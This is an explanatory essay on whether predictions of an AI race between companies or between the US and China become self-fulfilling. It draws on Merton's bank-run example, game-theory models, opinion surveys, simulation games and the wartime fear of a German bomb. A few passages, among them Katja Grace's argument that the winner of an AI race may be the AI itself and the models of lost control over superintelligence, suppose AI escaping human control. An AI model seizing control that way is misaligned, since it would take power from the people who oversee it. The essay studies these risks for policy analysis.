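# Self-fulfilling race predictions in AI development

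## What a self-fulfilling race prediction is and how to recognize one

A self-fulfilling race prediction is a public claim that rivals are competing, or soon will compete, to build a technology first. The claim comes true because people believe it and act on it. Critics have worried about such predictions in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2017. The supposed rivals may be companies or countries, especially the United States and China. The technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field.

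On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Wang, then chief executive of the AI training-data company Scale AI, wrote, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that an accompanying letter warned that China's capabilities were surging and offered a five-point plan to win. Senior officials now talk the same way. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this."

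Wang may only have described the world as it was. He may also have helped bring about a race by encouraging a new government to spend, deregulate and treat China as an opponent, all of which China would notice. How to tell these possibilities apart is still an open question. In November 2026, as Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to discuss AI in Shenzhen, Liu and Widder (2026) were asking in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* how real the race is.

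### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He started from a remark by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation". This false belief prompts new behavior that makes it true.

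Robert Merton's example is an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent and holds much of its money in liquid form, until a rumor spreads that it is about to fail. No bank can pay every depositor at once, so anyone who believes the rumor has good reason to withdraw before the others do. As the queue grows, it frightens more customers into withdrawing, and within two days the withdrawals have made the rumor true.

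Whoever started the rumor can now cite the bank's closure as proof that they were right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error". The same reasoning can mislead anyone judging race forecasts, because a race in 2026 would not show that people who announced one in 2017 had described 2017 correctly. Merton also described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prediction. People believe the forecast and act to prevent the predicted outcome, so the forecast fails. An example would be a warning about an AI race that led governments to agree on limits.

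Merton's definition fits AI badly in one respect. In his example, the bank was sound and the rumor about it was completely false. Race forecasts are rarely completely false, because some company or ministry is usually working on the technology already. It makes more sense to ask whether belief in the forecast made the competition start sooner, grow larger or run with fewer precautions.

### From banks to AI

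Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave the first full statement of the worry that AI race predictions could be self-fulfilling in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They were writing in November 2017, after China had announced that year that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Vladimir Putin also proclaimed in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (CNAS, *Killer Apps*, 2019).

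Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. These risks included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. Rhetoric can do damage even without an actual race, because a laboratory that wrongly believes a competitor is a month behind has the same reason to skip a safety test as one whose belief is correct. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up the distinction and argues that the race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

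The two researchers thought talk of a race partly reflected real changes, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and states announcing ambitious goals. They also looked for ways to encourage collaboration by describing the rush to develop AI differently. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best-paper award at the 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society where they presented it. The paper discusses potential risks, however, and determining whether the rhetoric has since produced a race requires evidence.

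### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the "AI race" tend to mix the claims that a race exists, that people exaggerate it, and that talking about it helps cause it.

Whether a race exists depends on what counts as winning. According to Transformer, Biden administration officials grew worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. The competition Sacks described, for customers and market share, plainly exists, but a national race to AGI is more doubtful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies were racing each other to AGI, while Beijing concentrated on spreading AI through China's economy.

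The charge of exaggeration is that talk of a race does not match what the rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

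Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the Wire China article and the research behind Transformer's account, so these sources are not independent. Measures of China's strength also differ. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and found that a main criticism was exaggeration of the Chinese threat; one author they cite counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. The shrinking gap makes it harder to dismiss American worry as unfounded, though a capable rival is not necessarily racing to AGI.

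Whether a forecast speeds up a race is a separate question from whether it is accurate. People may ignore an exaggerated forecast, or act on an accurate one and speed up the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues make a conditional claim that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race story becomes widely accepted. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* goes further and presents the rhetoric and lobbying as already creating "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". Critics rarely address the tension between saying that China is not racing and saying that race talk is self-fulfilling. If China is still not racing after nearly a decade of American talk about a race, that talk has so far not led China to race, whatever its effect in Washington and California.

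### Why motive settles less than it seems to

Much of the criticism concerns who profits from the race story. Wang is easy to criticize on these grounds because he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. He may also have believed what he said. Transformer acknowledges that some promoters of the race story sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns, while others want contracts, looser rules or investment returns.

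A forecaster's motive hardly affects whether a prediction fulfills itself. Depositors in Merton's bank cannot tell whether a frightened customer or a scheming competitor started the rumor, and the run on the bank is just as large either way. Fear and self-interest are also hard to separate because, as Merton observed, people often come to believe their own propaganda. Motive does matter when judging how accurately a forecast describes the rival, and a forecaster's financial interest is a good reason to look for other evidence.

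### Four channels from forecast to race

A forecast can lead to a race only through the actions of people who hear it. The four main channels are fear of the rival, investment, new entrants and political permission.

Fear is the most familiar way a race prediction fulfills itself. In the summer of 2025, the US government declared in the first line of its AI Action Plan that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it shows how a forecast made for Americans can weaken the case for restraint in China.

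The underlying problem is what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other, which responds in kind. In 1948, Merton described two nations that believe war is inevitable and answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones until the stockpiles help bring the war on. AI may be especially prone to this pattern. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a sudden burst of AI-driven progress could give one state a decisive advantage. A government that cannot see what its rival has, and fears that waiting for proof would be fatal, will rely heavily on forecasts of what the rival intends. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might push the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that such a race is extremely dangerous.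 If so, each side might prefer joint restraint and race only because it expects the other to. Game theorists have modeled this possibility with explicit payoffs.

Race predictions can influence investment by changing expected returns. If investors expect the first company to reach AGI to take nearly everything, leaving little for second place, they will pay for speed. Each large outlay then gives competitors a reason to match it. Governments spend for similar reasons. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and the defense software company Palantir pressed for more money to counter China. The timing is consistent with race predictions driving spending, but it cannot show that the lobbying caused the increase.

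A forecast can also lead new companies to enter the race. Someone who thinks a reckless or hostile competitor is about to win may decide that the responsible course is to compete. Their entry adds a competitor, whatever they do for safety. For example, researchers alarmed by the pace at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left to found Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies.

Political permission concerns what governments allow and support. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The next year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium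 on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that China would win without it, but it did not become law. AI Now Institute argues that the arms-race framing also wins American AI firms their government's support. Even if China does not react, looser rules at home are enough to speed up companies that are already racing each other.

### Four questions to put to each case

Because forecasts can influence a race through several channels and people's motives are mixed, almost any forecast can plausibly be called self-fulfilling. Four questions help test that claim.

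1. What did someone predict, and who was it? The evidence is the original text, with its date and the finish line it names. The date matters because a forecast cannot have caused a decision that people had already made.
2. What was the rival in fact doing? Budgets, equipment orders and internal plans count for most, along with what rivals said among themselves when they had no audience to impress. Public speeches count for less, since a government may boast of a program it has not funded or hide one that it has. Transformer relies on conduct when it points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which it considers necessary for any serious state-led AGI effort.
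3. What did people do in response, and what reason did they record? Minutes, memos and founding documents from the time are better than memoirs, because people tidy up their reasons afterwards.
4. Would they have done it anyway? Useful evidence includes plans that predate the forecast, the conduct of similar people who never believed it, and what happened once the belief changed.

An official who cites China in the recorded reasons for a policy may be using it as a pretext. Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A pretext is poor evidence that fear of China motivated the official, but if it persuaded people whose consent the policy needed, it can still be good evidence that citing China helped make the policy politically possible.

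The main objection to the idea is that a valuable technology draws competitors whatever anyone predicts. People would want the profit and military power AI could bring even if nobody predicted a race. Several people who dislike race talk accept part of this. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection, includes a warning that the arms-race framing can become self-fulfilling, but one of its contributors, Verity Harding, argues that national competition over AI is inevitable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say much the same in The Wire China, at least for now. A stronger version of the objection, described by He and Heeks, comes from neorealists, who explain what states do by the balance of power between them. They tend to see US-China rivalry as the inevitable result of a shift in that balance. The timing also partly supports the objection. American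 fears of losing an AI race emerged in 2017, after China published its plan, so at least some of the talk followed the competition.

Good answers to the first three questions cannot defeat this objection. Even if the records show a false forecast, an idle rival and a government that cited the forecast when it acted, an objector can reply that the same money would have arrived a year later in search of profit. Merton invented his bank example, so he could declare that the bank would otherwise have survived for many years. For a real case he needed evidence, and he found some in American labor history. White unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers, but the exclusion itself had produced the strikebreaking. Where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared.

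Few comparisons in AI are that clean, so answers to the fourth question will usually be partial and may differ from one channel to another. For example, ordinary commercial demand might explain most data center spending but very little of a legislature's decision to drop a safety rule. "Anyway" has to mean that the same step would have happened at about the same time, on the same scale and with the same safeguards. Harding's position shows why this precision is needed, since she holds that the competition would come regardless but that calling it an arms race still encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration.

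## When a forecast can start a race: models and experiments

Merton's depositors each wanted to withdraw only if the others would, so the rumor caused a run. If they had all needed their cash that day anyway, the rumor would have made no difference. The effect of a race forecast likewise depends on what the people who hear it stand to gain or lose. We can use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, to work out when a forecast matters.

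### One forecast in three games

Two rivals must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4, on a scale that combines profit, security and the danger of an accident. A rival that holds back while the other races gets 0. If one rival thinks the other will race with probability p, its expected payoff from holding back is 4(1 − p), or 4 − 4p. Its expected payoff from racing also depends on the payoff from racing alone and the payoff when both race. Changing only those two payoffs gives three well-known games.

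| Game | Racing alone pays | Both racing pays | Average value of racing | Holding back is best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 5 − 3p | never |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 3 − p | p is at most 1/3 |
| Chicken | 5 | −1 | 5 − 6p | p is at least 1/2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whenever 5 − 3p is greater than 4 − 4p, which simplifies to 1 + p > 0 and so holds for every probability p. If a forecast moved p from 0.1 to 0.9, the listener would still race, as they would have without it, so a forecast about the rival cannot cause this race.

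In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4 − 4p and racing is worth 3 − p, where p is the probability a side assigns to its rival racing. Holding back is therefore best while p is at most 1/3. Suppose one side starts with p at 0.2. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. A forecast then raises p to 0.4. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. If the other side hears the same forecast and reasons the same way, both race, both end up with 2 instead of 4, and the forecast comes true. But a forecast changes the decision only if it raises p past 1/3. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.3, or from 0.5 to 0.9, has no effect. People's prior beliefs therefore matter as much as how alarming the forecast is.

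Chicken takes its name from two drivers speeding toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Holding back is best once 4 − 4p is at least 5 − 6p, which means once 2p is at least 1. At p = 0.4 racing is worth 2.6 and holding back 2.4. At p = 0.6 racing is worth 1.4 and holding back 1.6. Here the forecast defeats itself, because a listener who becomes convinced that the other side will race gives way. (This also gives each side a reason to make its own racing look certain, in the hope that the other will give way first.)

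Real forecasts usually contain more than an estimate of p. A warning that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, for example, is about payoffs. Suppose it convinces a player in the stag hunt that being left behind would mean a payoff of −2 instead of 0. The expected payoff from holding back becomes 4 − 6p, and the tipping point falls from 1/3 to 1/5. A player who puts p at 0.3 would have held back before the warning but now races, even though its estimate of p hasn't changed. If the warning instead raises the payoff the player expects from racing alone from 3 to 5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

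### How a small fear spreads

The worked example takes p as given. In the model in Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), p results from the two sides' reasoning about each other. Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. A government that doesn't build while its rival does suffers a loss, d. Being the only one to build brings a small gain, μ. Building also has a cost, c, which covers anything that makes a leader reluctant to arm, including money, conscience and other uses for the budget. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's, and the two costs are unrelated.

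Every possible cost is lower than d, so a government that is sure its rival will build prefers to build too. Almost every government would still most prefer that nobody builds. The exceptions are the committed aggressors, which have a cost below μ and build whatever the rival does. They can be arbitrarily rare.

Some illustrative numbers show why the rarity of committed aggressors may not help. Let d be 10 and μ be 0.4, and let costs range evenly from 0 to 8. Five percent of possible governments are then committed aggressors. A government that sees a 5 percent chance of facing one prefers to build if its own cost is below 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88, which is true of 11 percent of possible governments. But then the chance that the rival builds is at least 11 percent, so every government with a cost below about 1.46, or 18 percent, prefers to build. Repeating this reasoning, which both governments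 do before either has built anything, raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, and then to everyone.

How far the chain runs depends on how costs are distributed. No matter how rare aggressors are, it runs to the end if, for every possible cost c, the share of governments with costs up to c, multiplied by d, is at least c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition, and an even spread of costs always meets it. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the chain can stop, because the chance of facing one is too small to justify arming. The chain also cannot start when both sides know exactly what one of them wants.

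Taken literally, this result means that when the condition holds, a race is certain whether or not anyone predicts it. A forecast could still matter where the condition fails, by persuading governments that eager rivals are more common than they had thought.

Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments talk before they choose. Each sends a public message, hawkish or dovish, that is not binding and has no direct effect on payoffs. It is hard to learn anything from such messages, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In their solution, moderately aggressive governments send the hawkish message. These governments are tempted to arm but not committed to it, and they care most about matching whatever the rival does. Peaceful governments and very aggressive ones both send the dovish message, though the aggressive ones are insincere.

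If both messages are hawkish, neither government builds, since each knows that the other is only moderately tough. If one is hawkish and one dovish, both build. If both are dovish, the peaceful governments hold back and the aggressive ones build. Because the middle group has identified itself, fear of the aggressive governments no longer spreads through it to the peaceful ones. If committed aggressors are rare enough, talking lowers the chance of a race from certainty to nearly zero. A peaceful government will occasionally trust an aggressor and suffer for it. The paper's example is Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

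In the model, each side chooses once, with no inspections and no chance to respond later. The sides fear each other's motives, and Baliga and Sjöström note that talk cannot prevent a race caused by false alarms in a bad warning system. Talk also achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, which they say a large advantage from striking first would make more likely. If a decisive strategic advantage from AI had the same effect, this kind of diplomacy would achieve little.

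### An outsider who addresses both sides

Most people who forecast an AI race do not decide national policy. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) adds a person without that power to their earlier game. Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Each may be a committed hawk, a committed dove, or a moderate who responds to what they expect the other to do. An outsider with influence in A's country knows exactly how A leans, and everyone knows what the outsider wants. The outsider's only possible action is to send one public message. The paper's real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped start the Second Intifada.

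Suppose two leaders, A and B, are in a game like a stag hunt, where each is more inclined to be hawkish the more likely the other is to be. A hawkish outsider wants A to take the hawkish action, and sends a message only when A is a moderate who would otherwise stay dovish but could be swayed by fear. B infers from the message that A is about to turn hawkish, and turns hawkish too unless B is a committed dove. A turns hawkish because A expects this reaction.

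A already knew everything the outsider knew, so the message changes A's behavior only because it changes B's. Similarly, an official in Washington who thinks a forecast of a Chinese sprint is nonsense may still have to account for it in planning if officials in Beijing will react to it.

The outsider also does harm by staying silent. Because the outsider speaks only when A is a moderate who can be frightened, B can infer from silence that A is not one. Both B and A then become somewhat more hawkish than they would be with no outsider. Both leaders, whatever their leanings, would be better off without the outsider. A dovish outsider cannot undo the harm in a stag hunt, because they would always send the calming message and B would learn nothing from it.

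If the game is closer to chicken, these results reverse. A peace campaigner in A's country makes B more hawkish, and A backs down out of fear, while a hawkish outsider has no influence. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) uses a related bargaining model to show that the game resembles chicken when conflict is very damaging or moving first brings little advantage.

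AI forecasters only loosely resemble the hawkish outsider. A laboratory head who briefs American officials may well know more about the mood in Washington than anyone in Beijing. But people disagree about what such executives want, and few executives know exactly how an official will lean. The 2012 paper also covers an outsider who does not know A's leanings. Provocation is then more likely to work when tension is already high. When tension is low, it can backfire, leaving B hawkish and A still dovish. Adding a second provocateur in B's country may make peace either more or less likely.

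### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams are already competing to build the first powerful AI, and models how careful each would be. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

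A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper compares teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of disaster of 0 percent when no capabilities are known, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when both are public. With five teams, the risks are 60, 67 and 67 percent, respectively.

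The danger of knowledge is clearest in the public case. The leading team has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by cutting further, so the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. At e = 1, reducing the lead from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the safety level from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 80 percent. Teams' knowledge is accurate in the model, but a false report of a narrow lead would reduce safety just as much if teams believed it.

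In this model, knowing nothing is always at least as safe as public or private knowledge. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability plays a small role. For example, with two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the risk is 73 percent when capabilities are public and 82 percent when they are private.

This finding is consistent with Baliga and Sjöström, who trace races to uncertainty, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the sides do not know each other's motives, and learning about them can calm both sides. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the sides learn about progress, which can make a close race more reckless. A forecaster who announces that China wants to dominate and is three months behind gives worrying information about both motives and progress.

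### Which game does AI resemble?

The usual case for racing is that if "we" do not build the technology, someone else will, and that this would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side must race even though both would prefer joint restraint. If AI development is such a dilemma, forecasts about rivals do not change the decision to race, and the charge that they are self-fulfilling mostly fails.

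Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, tested the idea formally for the research organization RAND. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger of catastrophe.

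A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the loss. If the loss is greater, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, as in the stag hunt. So despite its title, the report describes two possible games. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c = 1, both countries race whatever they expect of each other. If c = 3, each country gets 6 when both hold back and 3 when both accelerate. When only one accelerates, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Holding back is then best as long as p is at most 1/3, the same tipping point as in the worked example. In general, the tipping point is 1 minus the ratio of the gain to the loss.

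The game of Chicken cannot arise in this model because of the assumption that a single accelerating country already brings the full catastrophic harm on everyone, which leaves the other with nothing more to lose by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might do better to hold back even when the other races, and a forecast of a race could then be self-defeating.

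They also let the choice repeat until AGI arrives, with smaller returns along the way. Even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, countries may sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings good returns in the meantime. A country that defects gains once and then faces permanent racing. Restraint requires each side to detect the other's defection, which is why the report emphasizes verification. The repeated choice also suggests that a prediction that AGI is only a year or two away can do harm even if it isn't about a rival, because it makes those future returns look less important and so weakens restraint.

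In the RAND model, both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead of the other and the cost of losing control of superintelligence to exceed the value of winning. Each state either pauses or races, and a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

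The paper finds four "worlds", depending on C and the gap between the states. In one, both states race. In another, each pauses whatever the other does. A third, called Trust, is a stag hunt. In the last, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two values, the paper's formulas give a stag hunt for C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause, whatever each expects the other to do. At C = 3 the tipping point is about p = 0.52, so a forecast that made racing seem somewhat more likely than not would be enough to start a race.

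These numbers depend heavily on the 15 percent, which is based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys are evidence of researchers' opinions, not governments'. If racing carried a 1 percent risk and everything else in the formulas stayed the same, the stag-hunt range would shrink to between about 3.8 and 4.2.

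Roussel and colleagues also argue that perceptions of the danger are rising, which would make a moratorium more attractive to both states. Most of their evidence, including open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, dates from 2023 and 2024, before the US government declared a race for dominance in its AI Action Plan. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

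Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts rejects the race comparison more thoroughly. In a May 2023 essay for Time, "AI Is Not an Arms Race", she argued that someone can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might sprint anyway and be less careful. If a rival's sprint raises the danger and a second sprint raises it further, walking slowly can be best even for a selfish person. In the terms of the worked example, racing alone might be worth 3 and both racing −1, in which case holding back is best at every p.

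*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that speed may not be in the interest of the people building AI quickly, in answer to the objection that companies and countries are plainly racing. It compares them to rival cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before the others can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The distinction matters for policy because someone who believes that rivals have an unbreakable incentive to race will not try to talk them out of it. Forecasts could still encourage a race, however, because people act on the payoffs they believe in, even when they are mistaken.

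These authors disagree more about how dangerous the people in charge believe racing to be than about logic. Nobody has measured that belief. Abraham and colleagues accept that if the players share a high enough estimate of the risk, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game where cooperation is stable. Katzke and Futerman call the contest a trust dilemma, partly because they think the risks are that high. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, extended a later model to cumulative risks and found that such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

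In these models, forecasts have the most influence over leaders who take the danger seriously, because they would otherwise hold back. A leader who thinks AI is safe and winning is lucrative will race regardless, so hearing about a rival doesn't change that leader's decision.

### What experiments have tested

A direct test would involve telling some decision makers that a rival is racing, telling others nothing, and comparing what they do. No one appears to have run that test on people who set AI policy. The closest published experiment is part of a 2019 survey of American opinion by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The polling firm YouGov supplied 2,000 respondents.

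In the experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every respondent read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first quoted a National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

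Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with the military investment statement by 27 percent. The article urging Americans to stay ahead had little effect.

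The experiment cannot show whether race talk makes people more hawkish, because all the respondents, including those who saw no article, had already read that a race was beginning. It compared different ways of presenting that race. It does show that a warning about the consequences of racing can reduce support for racing, which is how a self-defeating prediction would begin. The Hawking article carried a similar warning but did not have the same effect, so the wording or the speaker may have mattered.

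More recent surveys measure how much Americans care about leading in AI, but they do not isolate the effect of being told about a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on 2,000 people polled that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and 37 percent gave it a 10. Pew Research Center (2026) used verbal categories in June 2026, and only 43 percent called American leadership in developing AI extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Pew's respondents were also three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say the United States was, though many were unsure.

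Voters can care about leading in AI and still be unwilling to give up stricter rules for it. In Change Research's April 2026 survey, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter AI rules when made to choose, even if China might take the lead. Every respondent was told about the trade-off and there was no comparison group, so the survey measures a preference and not the effect of a forecast. It does suggest that any political permission to move faster because of a race forecast would often have to come from officials and legislators, since the public is not demanding speed regardless of the consequences.

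Officials may also favor restraint less than the public does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed several countries, compared ordinary respondents with an elite group who combined high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs. The elite group favored safety over innovation less strongly than ordinary respondents did. If officials resemble that group, a public sample will overstate their support for restraint. The same study found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI, while Americans had no clear preference.

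Simulation games get closer to the decisions themselves than survey questions can, because players make choices over several simulated years while rivals in the room respond to them. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play senior politicians, their AI advisers and the executives of leading technology companies. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes it as a training workshop for present and future decision makers. Usually four teams represent governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

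*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races tended to destabilize the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams also found it hard to reconcile what companies wanted with what their countries needed.

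The facilitators' account can show how intelligent people talk themselves into a race when they face a competitor, but not how often real governments would do the same. The 43 games were workshops, not a controlled trial, and the observers were also running them. Players risk nothing when their country loses, and they don't have to explain their decisions to a legislature or a board. Most important for forecasts, the game casts players as competitors in AI development from the start, so it gives them the belief whose effect a test would need to measure. Matched sessions in which only some teams are told that their rival has begun to race would fix this last problem.

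## Three earlier races that began with a forecast: the German bomb, the missile gap and Japan's computers

Surveys and games have not yet shown how a race forecast affects people with real power, but historical records can help. In three earlier cases, governments acted on a forecast that a rival would win a technology race, and we now know roughly what the rival was doing at the time. Two of these cases still shape how people talk about AI. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and in 2025 commentators called the Chinese company DeepSeek's new model a "Sputnik moment".

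### The German bomb

On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible. Einstein (1939) ended with circumstantial evidence of a German weapons program but did not claim to know of one. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research.

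American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb in mid-1942. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, head of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about the German program and assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but points out that it also served Compton's goal of speeding up the American program.

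Compton was right about what the Germans knew. They had seen the same possibilities at the same time, but they judged a bomb to be harder and riskier than the Americans did. In 1942, as the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided not to give a bomb priority. Its leaders thought the effort would be immense and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. German scientists carried on with small-scale reactor research. According to Time, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that searched for a German bomb, told the Senate after the war that top German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away" and that the Allies were even further from success than Germany.

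So the Allies overestimated their rival and the Germans underestimated theirs. The German mistake helps explain why the Allied fear did not set off the race it predicted. A forecast can draw a rival into a race only if the rival hears it or sees its effects. Germany never heard the American alarm, so the alarm could not frighten it into a crash program. Einstein's warning was a private letter, and Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the project's secrecy was meant mainly to keep Germany from finding out about the Allied work.

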